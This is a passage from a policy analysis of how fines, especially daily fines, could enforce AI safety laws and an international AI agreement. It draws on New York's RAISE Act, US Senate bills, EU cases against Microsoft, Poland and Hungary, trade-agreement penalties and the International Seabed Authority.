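New York has already enacted a daily fine, though a very small one. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to file a disclosure with a state office. From 1 January 2027, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That comes to $365,000 for a full year, so a company with billions in revenue would probably care more about the public record of its failure to file. For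 other violations, including unreported incidents, the act sets fixed fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*.

RAISE Act 2.0, a bill two state legislators introduced in late October 2026, would amend the act to make fines of that size daily. A first violation would cost up to $1 million a day and a later one up to $3 million a day. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that the fine for a repeat violation could reach $90 million in 30 days. The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, as StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports, so the state would not have to wait for the fine to work.

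Some drafts in Congress still set a single sum. The Great American AI Act would charge $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Once fined, a developer would need another reason to fix the problem, such as the risk of a second fine for the same conduct.

The proposed rates look very different when compared with the hypothetical developer's net gain of $3 billion. The table assumes the authority charges the same amount every day and collects all of it.

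| Daily rate | Where it comes from | Days to offset $3 billion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Warner's first bill (minimum) | 30,000 | 82 |
| $250,000 | Schatz–Warner bill (maximum for one violation) | 12,000 | 33 |
| $1 million | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (minimum) | 3,000 | 8.2 |
| $2.74 million | 5% of the developer's average daily turnover, the limit in EU competition law | 1,095 | 3 |

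The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. At the minimum rate, the fines would not offset the developer's gain before the duty to take part lapsed. To offset it within 90 days, an authority would have to charge $33 million a day, or about 61 percent of the developer's revenue.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and probably stop them from treating fines as a business cost. That is plausible for a developer that only wants to avoid the expense of testing. But for the invented developer, $1 million a day is less than 2 percent of revenue and less than a fifth of what the forbidden model earns. The bill sets only a minimum, so a court could impose a larger fine, but that would deter the developer only if it expected the court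 to do so.

### Starting the clock

The total of a daily fine depends heavily on which day counts as the first. Suppose a developer puts a forbidden model on sale on 1 January. The authority discovers it and gives notice on 1 April, then issues a formal decision on 1 July, and the developer withdraws the model on 31 July. At $1 million a day, the fine is $212 million if counting starts with the sale, $122 million if it starts with the notice and $31 million if it starts with the decision.

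Starting the daily fine from the sale takes away more of the gain. However, the developer cannot reduce the number of days before it received notice, so charging for them works like a fixed fine whose size depends on how long the breach stayed hidden. Starting from the decision is fairer to a developer that honestly misread the rules, but it lets a dishonest one benefit from a slow investigation. The treaty could set a fixed fine for the period when the breach was hidden and start the daily fine when the developer receives notice.

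The authority also needs a duty with a clear deadline. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to supply material "on request" but sets no number of days, which could easily lead to a dispute over when a slow reply becomes a violation. A threshold in operations at least gives both sides the same number to work from. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board instead covers any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. A developer might discover months after release that someone else had modified its model in that way, and the parties would then have to argue about when its duty began.

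A grace period gives an honest party time to correct a mistake. New York's law on short-term rentals, *N.Y. Real Prop. Law § 447-E*, gives a host seven days to correct a violation, during which no further fines build up unless the host commits a new violation at a different property. A law on social media companies, *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*, gives a company thirty days from notification to fix the problem and cancels the penalty if it does.

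A thirty-day grace period would be reasonable for a form with a missing page. It would be a mistake to offer it to a developer that skips a safety test, because the company could sell the untested model for a month, complete the test on the last day and pay nothing. An AI agreement could limit grace to paperwork and allow it only once for each duty. It could also make the fine run from the first day if the developer misses the extended deadline, so that only developers that correct the problem in time benefit.

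### Stopping it

With a repeating fine, someone has to decide when the breach is over. If the developer decides, it can stop the fine with a false statement. If only the authority can decide, the developer may keep paying after it has fixed the breach, while officials work through a backlog. The social media law leaves the decision to the enforcing authority, which must be satisfied that the company has verifiably cured the violation, but the provision sets no deadline for that check.

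A workable rule would pause the fine on the day the developer files evidence of compliance and give inspectors perhaps fourteen days to object. If their objection proved correct, the fine would resume and also cover the days since the filing. RAISE Act 2.0 includes some parts of such a system. It would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings and state-licensed independent examiners to assess its safety practices. An international agency could use similar examiners, provided the developer did not choose them.

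Withdrawing a model from sale is easy to check, and Warner's first bill sensibly uses this by running the fine only while the model remains available. Deleting a model is much harder to prove because a copy may remain on a disk that no inspector knows about. If someone has already published the weights, the developer cannot undo the release. A daily fine then serves no purpose, and the authority should replace it with a fixed fine for the damage.

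If an appeal pauses a repeating fine, a developer can gain time by appealing even when it expects to lose. But if the fine continues to accumulate, a developer with a good case may give in because it cannot afford to wait. The treaty could let the fine continue during the appeal and require repayment with interest if the developer wins. This would reduce the benefit of delay while allowing the authority's errors to be corrected.

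Drafters must also decide what counts as one violation. A developer that files nothing for three models, each of which needs two documents, could have committed one, three or six violations. At $250,000 per violation per day, the fine would be $250,000, $750,000 or $1.5 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal text leaves open whether a developer that withholds its code and releases the model anyway commits one violation or two, since it breaks both the duty to cooperate and the ban on release. New York's rental rules treat a different property as a new violation. An AI agreement could similarly treat each model as a separate violation, but count several defects in one filing as a single violation.

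### Three and a half years of pressure on Microsoft

The European Commission's dispute with Microsoft shows how periodic fines work against a rich company that contests what compliance means. In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems by withholding information that rivals needed to make their office servers work properly with Windows, and by tying its media player to Windows. The Commission imposed a fixed fine of €497 million and ordered Microsoft to disclose the server information on reasonable terms within 120 days. Microsoft asked the EU courts to suspend the order and lost in December 2004.

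The Commission imposed no daily fine for this period. In November 2005 it set a new deadline of 15 December and threatened Microsoft with a fine of up to €2 million for each day it was late. In July 2006 it concluded that Microsoft's technical documents were still incomplete and inaccurate. It fined the company €1.5 million a day for the 187 days from 16 December to 20 June, a total of €280.5 million, and raised the threatened rate to €3 million a day.

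Microsoft and the Commission then argued over price. Microsoft had initially asked rivals for 2.98 percent of their revenue from a product in return for the information alone. It cut the rate in May 2007, after formal objections from the Commission, and on 22 October it accepted a single payment of €10,000 instead, which the Commission treated as compliance. In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the 488 days up to 21 October, or about €1.84 million a day. The EU's General Court reduced the fine to €860 million in 2012 because the Commission had allowed Microsoft, in a 2005 letter, to keep some restrictions on open-source developers until the court ruled on the main case.

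Microsoft complied three years and seven months after the original decision, by which time it had incurred €1.14 billion in periodic fines, more than twice the fixed fine. It made concessions as the periodic fines accumulated, first on the documents and then on the price, so they probably had some effect. But the final concession came five weeks after the court upheld most of the 2004 decision, when Microsoft had lost its best chance of avoiding compliance altogether. One case can't show how much of the result was due to the fines and how much to the judgment.

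The daily fine on Microsoft may have been too low. The company's revenue in those years was roughly €100 million a day, so the fine took about 2 percent of it, well below the legal maximum of 5 percent. The threat was also less immediate than a daily rate suggests, because the Commission set each total afterwards instead of billing Microsoft every day. EU law also allows the Commission to reduce the final sum once a company complies, which gives the company a reason to comply late rather than never.

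To check compliance, the Commission required Microsoft to pay for a monitoring trustee with access to the company's staff and source code. In 2007 the court struck down this requirement because the Commission had no power to impose it. A treaty that relies on outside examiners would have to grant them access in its own text.

An AI agreement could avoid some of the delay by attaching daily fines to duties that a party has either clearly met or clearly not met. It is easier to settle whether a report has arrived than whether a price is reasonable, and a requirement for "adequate safety testing" could lead to the same sort of dispute as the price. Even a much quicker case might be too slow for a frontier model, which a developer could profit from and replace within two years. Microsoft also had a large European business to protect. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, sent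 a French regulator no proof of compliance even though the regulator had added a daily fine to its order.

### A time limit on the fine

A repeating fine with no time limit can grow absurdly large, particularly when the offender can't comply. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The EU regulation on its sanctions lets it impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of a breach, but for no more than six months from the date set in the decision.

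Under the same rule, the invented developer would pay $2.74 million a day for about 182 days, or $0.5 billion in total. That is 2.5 percent of its annual revenue and a sixth of its gain from the breach. The developer could calculate this total on the first day, so a periodic fine with a short time limit is close to a fixed fine paid in instalments. The pressure to comply also weakens as the last day approaches, because complying saves less money.

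The six-month limit does less harm in banking because the ECB has stronger powers in reserve. It can remove a bank's managers or withdraw the licence the bank needs to operate. An AI authority that could order a pause in development could accept the same limit, because it could order the pause when the six months ended. An authority with no other tool would lose its only means of pressure on a date the offender knew in advance.

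### When a fine becomes a price

A company may see a known daily rate as a fee for permission. The usual evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a twenty-week experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

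Lateness in the centres with the fine rose over the next few weeks to roughly double its earlier level, while the comparison centres showed no such change. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have been unsure how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment. Or they may have felt obliged to the teachers until the fine turned the teachers' extra time into something they could buy. At 10 shekels, that time was cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The lasting effect fits the second explanation better, because removing the fine did not restore the obligation. But parents might also have concluded that the centres had no harsher penalty to impose.

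The experiment is weaker evidence about AI developers than its fame suggests. It covered ten centres and tested one small fine. The fine was also fixed for each late pick-up, so a parent already eleven minutes late could stay away for another hour without paying more. A fine for each further minute might have shortened delays, even if the number of late parents had still gone up. Executives considering a $3 billion breach probably also feel less personal obligation to a treaty body than parents feel to a teacher waiting with their child.

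A repeating fine can still become a price for breaking the rules, because companies budget for known costs. At a flat $1 million a day, the hypothetical developer can budget $365 million a year and carry on. Paying might even help its public relations, since it could claim to be doing what the law required. A state could also pay the fine and continue a secret programme after inspectors had exposed it.

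One response is to make the amount uncertain, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does by setting a minimum and no maximum. Uncertainty alone does little to deter a company that is indifferent to risk, because such a company compares only the average fine with its daily gain. If the rate is equally likely to be $1 million or $5 million a day, it plans for $3 million and keeps selling a model that earns it $5.5 million a day. Uncertainty deters cautious companies more, but it also makes honest ones more afraid of being fined wrongly.

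A rising daily fine works better. If it starts at $1 million a day and doubles every 30 days, it reaches $8 million a day on day 91 and from then on exceeds what the developer earns from the model. The developer can therefore calculate the date by which it should stop. An authority could start at $8 million a day and reach that level three months sooner, but it would then treat an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate refusal.

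## How have international agreements fined states?

Since 13 June 2024 Hungary has owed the European Union €1 million a day for breaking EU asylum law, and in early December 2026 the two sides were still negotiating an end to the fine. Few other states have faced a repeating fine of that size. Most treaties contain no fines, and the few trade agreements that allow them cap them at low amounts. Most of the evidence on whether fines change what governments do therefore comes from the EU.

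### How the EU fines its members

Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU's Court of Justice fine member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, starts a case by sending the state a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion, and takes the state to court if it still has not complied. A first judgment normally carries no fine. If the state does not comply with it, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty payment, or both.

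The lump sum is a fixed fine for the time the breach has already lasted. The penalty payment is a periodic fine that runs from the second judgment until the state complies.

The system's weakness is that it is slow. The Court first ruled against Hungary in December 2020 and fined it three and a half years later. The process is faster when a state fails to report the national laws an EU directive requires. The Commission can ask for fines in its first case against the state, but the Court cannot impose more than the Commission proposes.

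The European Commission calculates its proposed penalty by multiplying four numbers. Its *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) gives the flat rate and the ability-to-pay factor below. The other two numbers are invented to illustrate a moderately serious breach by Hungary that has continued for 20 months since the first judgment.

| Factor | How the Commission sets it | Example |
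|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | Same for every state, adjusted for inflation | €3,560 a day |
| Seriousness | 1 to 20 | 10 |
| Duration | 1 to 3, rising by 0.1 a month | 2 |
| Ability to pay (n) | The state's GDP divided by the average for all members | 0.31 |

Hungary's penalty would be 3,560 × 10 × 2 × 0.31, or €22,072 a day. Germany, whose ability-to-pay factor is 6.49, would pay €462,088 a day for the same breach. The lump sum uses a lower flat rate of €1,190 and leaves out the duration factor, because it already counts each day since the first judgment. Over 600 days, Hungary's lump sum would be about €2.2 million, above its minimum of €1.03 million.

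Until 2024 the European Commission gave population a one-third weight when calculating a state's ability to pay. The Court rejected this in a case against Poland because a large population does not necessarily make a state better able to pay, and the Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) switched to GDP alone. The same document requires a penalty to exceed what a state gains from the infringement. But none of the four factors in the formula measures that gain, so the formula could easily produce a fine that is in proportion to the state's economy but far too small to make it comply.

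The Court can impose more than the formula gives, because outside the faster procedure it sets whatever amount it considers appropriate. In the asylum case against Hungary, the Commission asked for about €16,400 a day, and the Court imposed about €1 million, roughly sixty times as much. Even at the top of both scales, the formula would give only €66,216 a day for Hungary, and it could reach €1 million a day only for Germany.

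The EU's formula would be weakest against the states that matter most to an AI agreement. The American economy is about forty times the size of the average EU member's, so the highest possible fine on the United States would be around €8.5 million a day, or €3.1 billion a year. That is close to what the hypothetical developer gains from a single forbidden training run. A fine equal to Hungary's as a share of GDP would be about €130 million a day for the United States. A treaty that copied the EU's method would need a much higher flat rate for serious breaches, or a court as free as the EU's to ignore the formula.

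### Poland's courts, mine and forest

The Court first fined a member state in 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day over a waste dump on Crete. Greece closed the dump the following year, after incurring about €5 million in fines. Poland's disputes with the Court were harder to settle.

In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland left the chamber in place, and in October the Court's vice-president fined it €1 million a day. The fine enforced an interim order and did not fall under Article 260. A court makes an interim order to prevent damage while it is still considering a case, so Poland faced the fine before any final judgment. An AI tribunal would need a similar power, because a training run could finish long before the tribunal decided whether the run was lawful.

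Poland refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to the country. In July 2022 Poland abolished the chamber and gave its work to a new body. The Court considered this a partial remedy and halved the daily fine in April 2023. The fine ended that June, when the Court gave its final judgment. It had run at the full rate for about 534 days and at half the rate for another 45, for a total of roughly €557 million.

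The fine may have contributed to the 2022 reform, but Poland had a larger incentive. The Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery grants and loans, and would release them only if Poland changed its disciplinary system. A fine of €1 million a day would take 96 years to reach that sum.

Two smaller cases ended differently. In 2017 the Court threatened to fine Poland at least €100,000 a day if it kept logging in the protected Białowieża forest, and Poland withdrew the machines and avoided the fine. In 2021 the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to mine lignite at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland kept mining because the pit supplied a large power station. By the time it settled with the Czech government in February 2022, it owed about €68 million. Poland lost little by stopping the logging, whereas closing the mine would have threatened jobs and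 electricity supplies, so what Poland stood to gain by continuing probably explains the difference better than the size of the fine.

The Commission collected the Turów fine despite the settlement. Poland challenged several of the Commission's deductions, and the EU's General Court dismissed the challenges over the disciplinary chamber in February 2025, according to Portfolio's *Váratlan lépést tett Magyar Péter az uniós gigabírság ügyében* (2026). A treaty should state in advance whether a settlement between two governments cancels a fine. If it does, they may trade the fine for concessions on something else, and the other parties lose the protection it gave them.

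### Hungary's billion euros

The 2020 judgment found that Hungary had made it almost impossible to claim asylum on its territory. People generally had to register their intention at a Hungarian embassy abroad first. In June 2024, the Court fined Hungary €200 million plus €1 million a day. It held that Hungary "is deliberately evading" the earlier ruling, according to TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws*.

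Viktor Orbán's government neither changed the rules nor paid on time, so the Commission began to collect by offset, deducting the unpaid fines from money owed to Hungary. EU rules allow it to deduct from almost any such payment and to add interest at 4.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's base rate, Portfolio reports. After two years the fines had reached €930 million, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. By 3 December 2026 they came to about €1.1 billion before interest.

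Deducting the fine from EU payments to Hungary collected the money but did not make Hungary comply. It may even have made defiance easier, because ministers did not have to ask parliament for the money and voters did not see a payment leave the treasury. The fine was a little under 0.2 percent of Hungary's GDP a year. Orbán had campaigned for a decade on keeping migrants out, and he probably considered that a tolerable price.

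Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election in April 2026. As prime minister-elect, Magyar asked the Commission to suspend the deductions. It first refused, then agreed to see what it could do. Portfolio explains that the Commission had very little legal freedom to help. The obligation stays with the state when the government changes, the Commission cannot alter a sum the Court has set, and Hungary has no ordinary right of appeal. Hungary could ask for more time to pay, but would normally have to accept interest and provide security.

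By July the fine had grown by another €69 million under the new government. Magyar called it unjust because other members were now restricting migration too, according to Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate*. He wanted the money back, and pointed out that the EU needs a unanimous vote to pass its budget. A state that loses in court can thus try to recover its fine by threatening to block something else, and the United States or China could make many more such threats.

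Hungary might be able to end the fine by letting two temporary laws expire at the end of 2026. One declares a migration emergency and the other contains the embassy rule. In September Magyar suggested applying compliant rules for as little as one day to end the fine, then introducing equally strict rules in a form compatible with EU law. Legal experts doubted that letting the laws lapse would satisfy the Court, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026).

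On 3 December Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026) reported that a deal was close and that Hungary's draft budget for 2027 set aside nothing for the fine. The Commission still insisted that Hungary carry out the judgments in full. A state could try the same manoeuvre under an AI agreement by closing a forbidden data centre for an inspection and reopening it a week later. The treaty could restart the fine, at the rate it had reached, if the state returns to substantially the same conduct within a year or two.

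Hungary responded very differently to the money the EU was withholding over corruption and the rule of law. In May 2026 Magyar and the Commission's president agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion, equal to about 45 years of the daily fine. Over the summer parliament amended more than a hundred laws, most of them on corruption and the independence of judges, according to Mediafax's *Ungaria, aproape de deblocarea a 10 miliarde de euro din fondurile UE*. Magyar wanted many of those reforms anyway, so it is less clear how much of the different response was due to the larger sum.

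Orbán's record is better evidence, because he did not want the reforms. His government still met enough conditions for the Commission to release about €10 billion in 2023, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt a válasz Brüsszelből* (2026). The European Parliament considered the release unjustified and sued. Even so, his government made at least some concessions on its courts when much more money was at stake than the €1 million a day it accepted losing over asylum.

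### Small, capped fines in trade agreements

The United States, Canada and Mexico signed two side agreements to their free trade deal, NAFTA, in 1993, one on labour and one on the environment. Each allowed a panel to fine a government for persistently failing to enforce its own laws. Fines were capped at $20 million in the first year and at 0.007 percent of the total trade in goods between the parties after that. With trade of $1 trillion a year, the cap would have been $70 million.

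A ceiling on fines that is tied to trade rises as trade grows, without renegotiation, which is useful in a treaty that may last for decades. But trade has little to do with what a government saves by neglecting pollution or workplace safety, and even less to do with what it gains from a secret AI programme. Two rivals that traded less with each other would also face a lower ceiling.

The procedure was the greater obstacle to a fine. Two of the three governments had to vote to convene a panel, and if the panel upheld the complaint, the offender had to be given a chance to agree on a plan of action before it could be fined. The labour agreement allowed fines only over child labour, minimum wages and workplace safety, so a government could suppress trade unions without risking one. Neither the labour agreement nor the environmental one led to a fine before a new trade deal replaced NAFTA in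 2020.

The Dominican Republic–Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA-DR), which the United States signed with six countries in 2004, has a simpler limit of $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation. A panel can set a payment up to that amount when a government fails to enforce its labour or environmental laws, and the payment recurs each year until the government complies. As under the NAFTA side agreements, the money goes into a fund for better enforcement in the offending country. That is sensible if a labour ministry has too few inspectors, but it weakens the deterrent because the state gets much of the benefit of its own fine.

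In 2008 American and Guatemalan trade unions complained that Guatemala was not protecting workers who tried to organise. The United States opened formal consultations in 2010 and asked for a panel in 2011. It then suspended the case while the two governments worked out an 18-point plan for Guatemala to strengthen its labour inspections and make employers obey court orders. The United States decided that Guatemala had not done enough and resumed the case in 2014.

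The United States lost its case against Guatemala in 2017, nine years after the complaint, so Guatemala was not fined. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But CAFTA-DR prohibits only a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" that affects trade between the parties, and the panel concluded that the United States had not proved this.

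The definition of the breach mattered far more in this case than the $15 million cap. If an AI agreement penalised only training runs that "materially affect international security", a state could admit to a run and then argue for years about its effects. A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, would avoid that argument if the treaty made exceeding the limit a breach in itself.

### Why deficit fines have hardly been used

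The EU's fiscal rules have allowed fines since the 1990s. Governments should keep their annual deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and the EU can fine a euro country that repeatedly ignores instructions to reduce a larger deficit. Since a 2024 revision, the fine has been up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action. At the maximum rate, France would owe about €1.5 billion every six months, which would add up to 0.5 percent of its GDP after five years.

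No government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by the time the EU reformed its deficit rules in 2024. In 2003, finance ministers halted the procedure against France and Germany, although both had broken the limit. Each minister had reason to be lenient, because their own country might need the same leniency later.

A 2011 reform was meant to remove this discretion by making a fine proposed by the Commission take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. The rule was first seriously tested in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had both missed their targets and Spain could have owed about €2 billion. But the reform had only moved the political decision from the ministers to the Commission, which recommended a fine of zero, citing the difficult economic situation and the two governments' promises of reform. The ministers agreed.

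Leniency was easy to defend on economic grounds. Fining a government that already spends more than it collects increases the deficit the fine is meant to reduce. By 2016 Spain had also been through years of high unemployment, and a large fine could have strengthened parties that opposed the EU. The 2024 reform lowered the fines partly to make them easier to impose, but it did not address governments' reluctance to punish each other.

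The EU has fined two governments for inaccurate statistics. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. The fines were modest, covered specific faults that auditors could document, and did not require either country to change its economic policy. States in an AI agreement might likewise accept fines for false declarations of chips or compute well before they accepted fines for breaking the central limit. Fines for false declarations would still be useful, because inspectors rely on those declarations to find larger breaches.

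### Security treaties do without fines

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are the closest in purpose to a limit on AI development, and breaches of them go to a political body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006 after years of undeclared nuclear work, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures, and bring grave cases to the United Nations. In 2021 they suspended Syria's vote in the organisation that implements the convention because Syria had used chemical weapons.

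In agreements between great powers, the main threat is that the other side will stop cooperating. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a missile defence treaty did not allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. This threat failed with a later treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

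Fines are poorly suited to such breaches. A government that wants a nuclear weapon badly enough to risk sanctions or war would be unlikely to give it up to save a few billion dollars, and a fine might suggest that it could keep the weapon after paying. For late declarations and other minor breaches, though, these treaties have the same gap as the drafted AI treaties.

### Unable to comply, or unwilling?

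Scholars of international law have long disagreed about whether penalties do much to make states comply. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate the terms to suit their interests, and their officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it each time. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, to a lack of money, staff or expertise, and to the time that social and economic changes take. They recommend reporting, consultation and technical help rather than sanctions, which they regard as expensive for the states that impose them and likely to fall mainly on weak states.

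Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement brings larger benefits, but it also gives each member more to gain by cheating while the others comply. Depth raises the net gain N in the basic condition for deterrence, so the expected penalty has to rise too. Compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

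Routine EU cases fit the first view quite well. Most end quickly with a change to a law or an administrative correction, according to Portfolio's *Uniós eljárások garmadáját hagyja az Orbán-kormány Magyar Péter vezetésére, súlyos bírságok születhetnek* (2026). In a single round of decisions, the European Commission's *November infringement package* (2023) closed 73 cases that states had resolved without further proceedings. A fine was possible in all of these cases, so they cannot show that consultation alone would have worked. But only a small share of cases leads to a fine, and many involve a ministry that missed a deadline.

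Guatemala had weak institutions and CAFTA-DR had vague wording, the two causes of non-compliance that Chayes and Chayes emphasise. Yet the cooperative plan they would have recommended did not produce enough change to satisfy the United States. The deficit rules are stronger evidence against their view. France and Germany had capable finance ministries and a clear numerical limit, and they exceeded it because complying would have meant unpopular cuts or taxes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect states to break a demanding rule that lacks credible penalties.

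The Court found that Hungary's breach was deliberate, so more advice from Brussels would not have ended it. The fine did not end it either. Supporters of enforcement can argue that the fine was too small to outweigh what Orbán gained politically. They could say this whenever a fine fails, but it is more convincing here because Orbán did change the rules for judges in return for €10 billion. The comparison is imperfect, though, because changing those rules may have lost him fewer votes than admitting asylum seekers would have.

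An AI agreement would contain both kinds of duty. A smaller country that hosts a few data centres may lack engineers who can check a declaration of compute, and it would benefit more from training and equipment than from a fine. A government that hides a training run in a military laboratory understands the rule. The depth argument applies especially to such a government, because a compute limit would require the leading states to give up something they value highly. The treaty could first respond to administrative failures with help and a deadline, and reserve immediate penalties for concealment and breaches of the central limit.

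### What the EU has that an AI agreement would lack

EU members have accepted a court whose jurisdiction they cannot refuse case by case. National judges apply its rulings, and governments bring cases there against each other and against the Commission, so even a state that loses has reasons to keep the court working. The United States and China share no such court. A new tribunal might impose its first large fine before it had made any other important decision.

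The Commission could deduct more than half a billion euros in fines from Poland's EU budget payments because it owed Poland far more than that. An international AI agency would probably collect contributions from the United States and China and pay them nothing, so it would have no payments to deduct fines from. The parties could create something to withhold, such as access to chips or money deposited in advance, but they would have to agree on it before any dispute began.

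Leaving the EU is also very costly, because a departing state loses its place in the single market. Hungary and Poland defied the Court for years without trying to leave. A state could leave an AI agreement and lose much less, so a heavy fine could drive it out.

A treaty can allow a state to be fined for earlier breaches even after it withdraws. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the United Kingdom to pay €32 million for letting private pleasure boats use low-tax diesel. The country had left the EU more than three years before, but its withdrawal agreement let the Court still rule on the case.

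## Who could fine an AI developer under an international agreement?

An agreement that penalises companies as well as their governments must specify who imposes the fine. This could be an international body, a regional authority such as the European Commission acting for its own market, or each government under a national law that the agreement requires.

Four existing or proposed systems show how these arrangements differ. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining beneath international waters. Money from a planned charge on ship emissions would go into an international fund, but governments had not adopted the charge by December 2026. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to punish companies that bribe foreign officials.

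| | Seabed Authority | Shipping charge | European Commission | Anti-Bribery Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | UN treaty and a contract with the company | Amendment to a pollution treaty | EU law | National laws required by treaty |
| Investigator | The Authority's inspectors, under draft rules | Governments where ships register or dock | The Commission's AI Office and outside experts | National police and prosecutors |
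| Decision-maker | A council of 36 states | A fixed formula | The Commission | National courts or prosecutors |
| Appeal | Seabed Disputes Chamber | National procedures | EU courts | National courts |
| Destination of the money | Not fixed in the treaty | International fund | EU budget | National treasuries |

### Fines under a contract

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals of the international seabed under the Seabed Authority's control. To mine there, a company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority, according to Mining Technology. By signing the contract, the company accepts that the Authority may penalise it.

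Under Article 18 of the convention's Annex III, the Authority may suspend or end a company's contract if the company commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings. For other violations, or in place of suspension, it may impose "monetary penalties proportionate to the seriousness of the violation". The article sets no amounts and no cap.

A company can challenge a penalty from the International Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whose eleven judges come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Authority cannot collect until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies. The chamber can decide whether the Authority broke the contract or misused its powers, but it cannot replace the Authority's judgement with its own. Member states must enforce the chamber's rulings as they would those of their own highest courts.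 An AI treaty could copy this enforcement rule, so that an agency could collect a fine from a developer's domestic bank account without a second trial.

The Authority does not appear to have ever fined a contractor, and it has had little occasion to, because its contracts have covered only exploration. States were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining in 2025. *The Pew Charitable Trust's Commentary on the Revised Consolidated Text* (2025) reproduces a draft regulation that repeats the principle of proportionate penalties and leaves the details to later standards. Under an earlier draft from the International Seabed Authority (2023), a chief inspector would visit contractors after giving reasonable notice, and a compliance committee would recommend penalties to the Council. Some of the Council's member states sponsor mining companies, so a contractor's own sponsor could help decide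 whether to fine it.

An AI agency could use the same method by requiring developers to sign a contract before training above a certain amount of compute. But it would be in a weaker position than the Authority, which controls access to minerals that no government owns. Data centres stand on national territory, so a developer would need the agency's contract only if its home state's law required one.

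Even the Authority cannot penalise every company that might mine the international seabed. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply for a licence under the law of the United States, which has never joined the convention. *A Commentary on the International Seabed Authority's (ISA) FAQs for the media* argues that nobody may mine the international seabed outside the convention's framework. But Article 18 penalises contractors, so it would not cover a subsidiary with no contract. Other subsidiaries of the same firm hold exploration contracts, which gives the Authority some leverage. A frontier developer could likewise move a forbidden training run to a subsidiary outside the agreement, so its contract would need to bind the whole corporate group.

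Sponsoring states must themselves "ensure, within their legal systems," that their contractors comply. In a 2010 paper for the International Seabed Authority, the Pacific state of Nauru asked what "ensure" meant. The chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsor must pass suitable laws and make a real effort to enforce them, but does not have to guarantee the company's conduct. An AI treaty with the same rule could fine a home state for lax supervision. If the state had honestly tried to prevent a secret run, only the developer would be fined.

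### A charge that ships would pay into an international fund

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping. Under its Net-Zero Framework, ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage would report each year how much greenhouse gas they emit per unit of energy. A ship that exceeded the emission limits could use credits from cleaner ships or buy "remedial units" from a fund that the IMO would manage.

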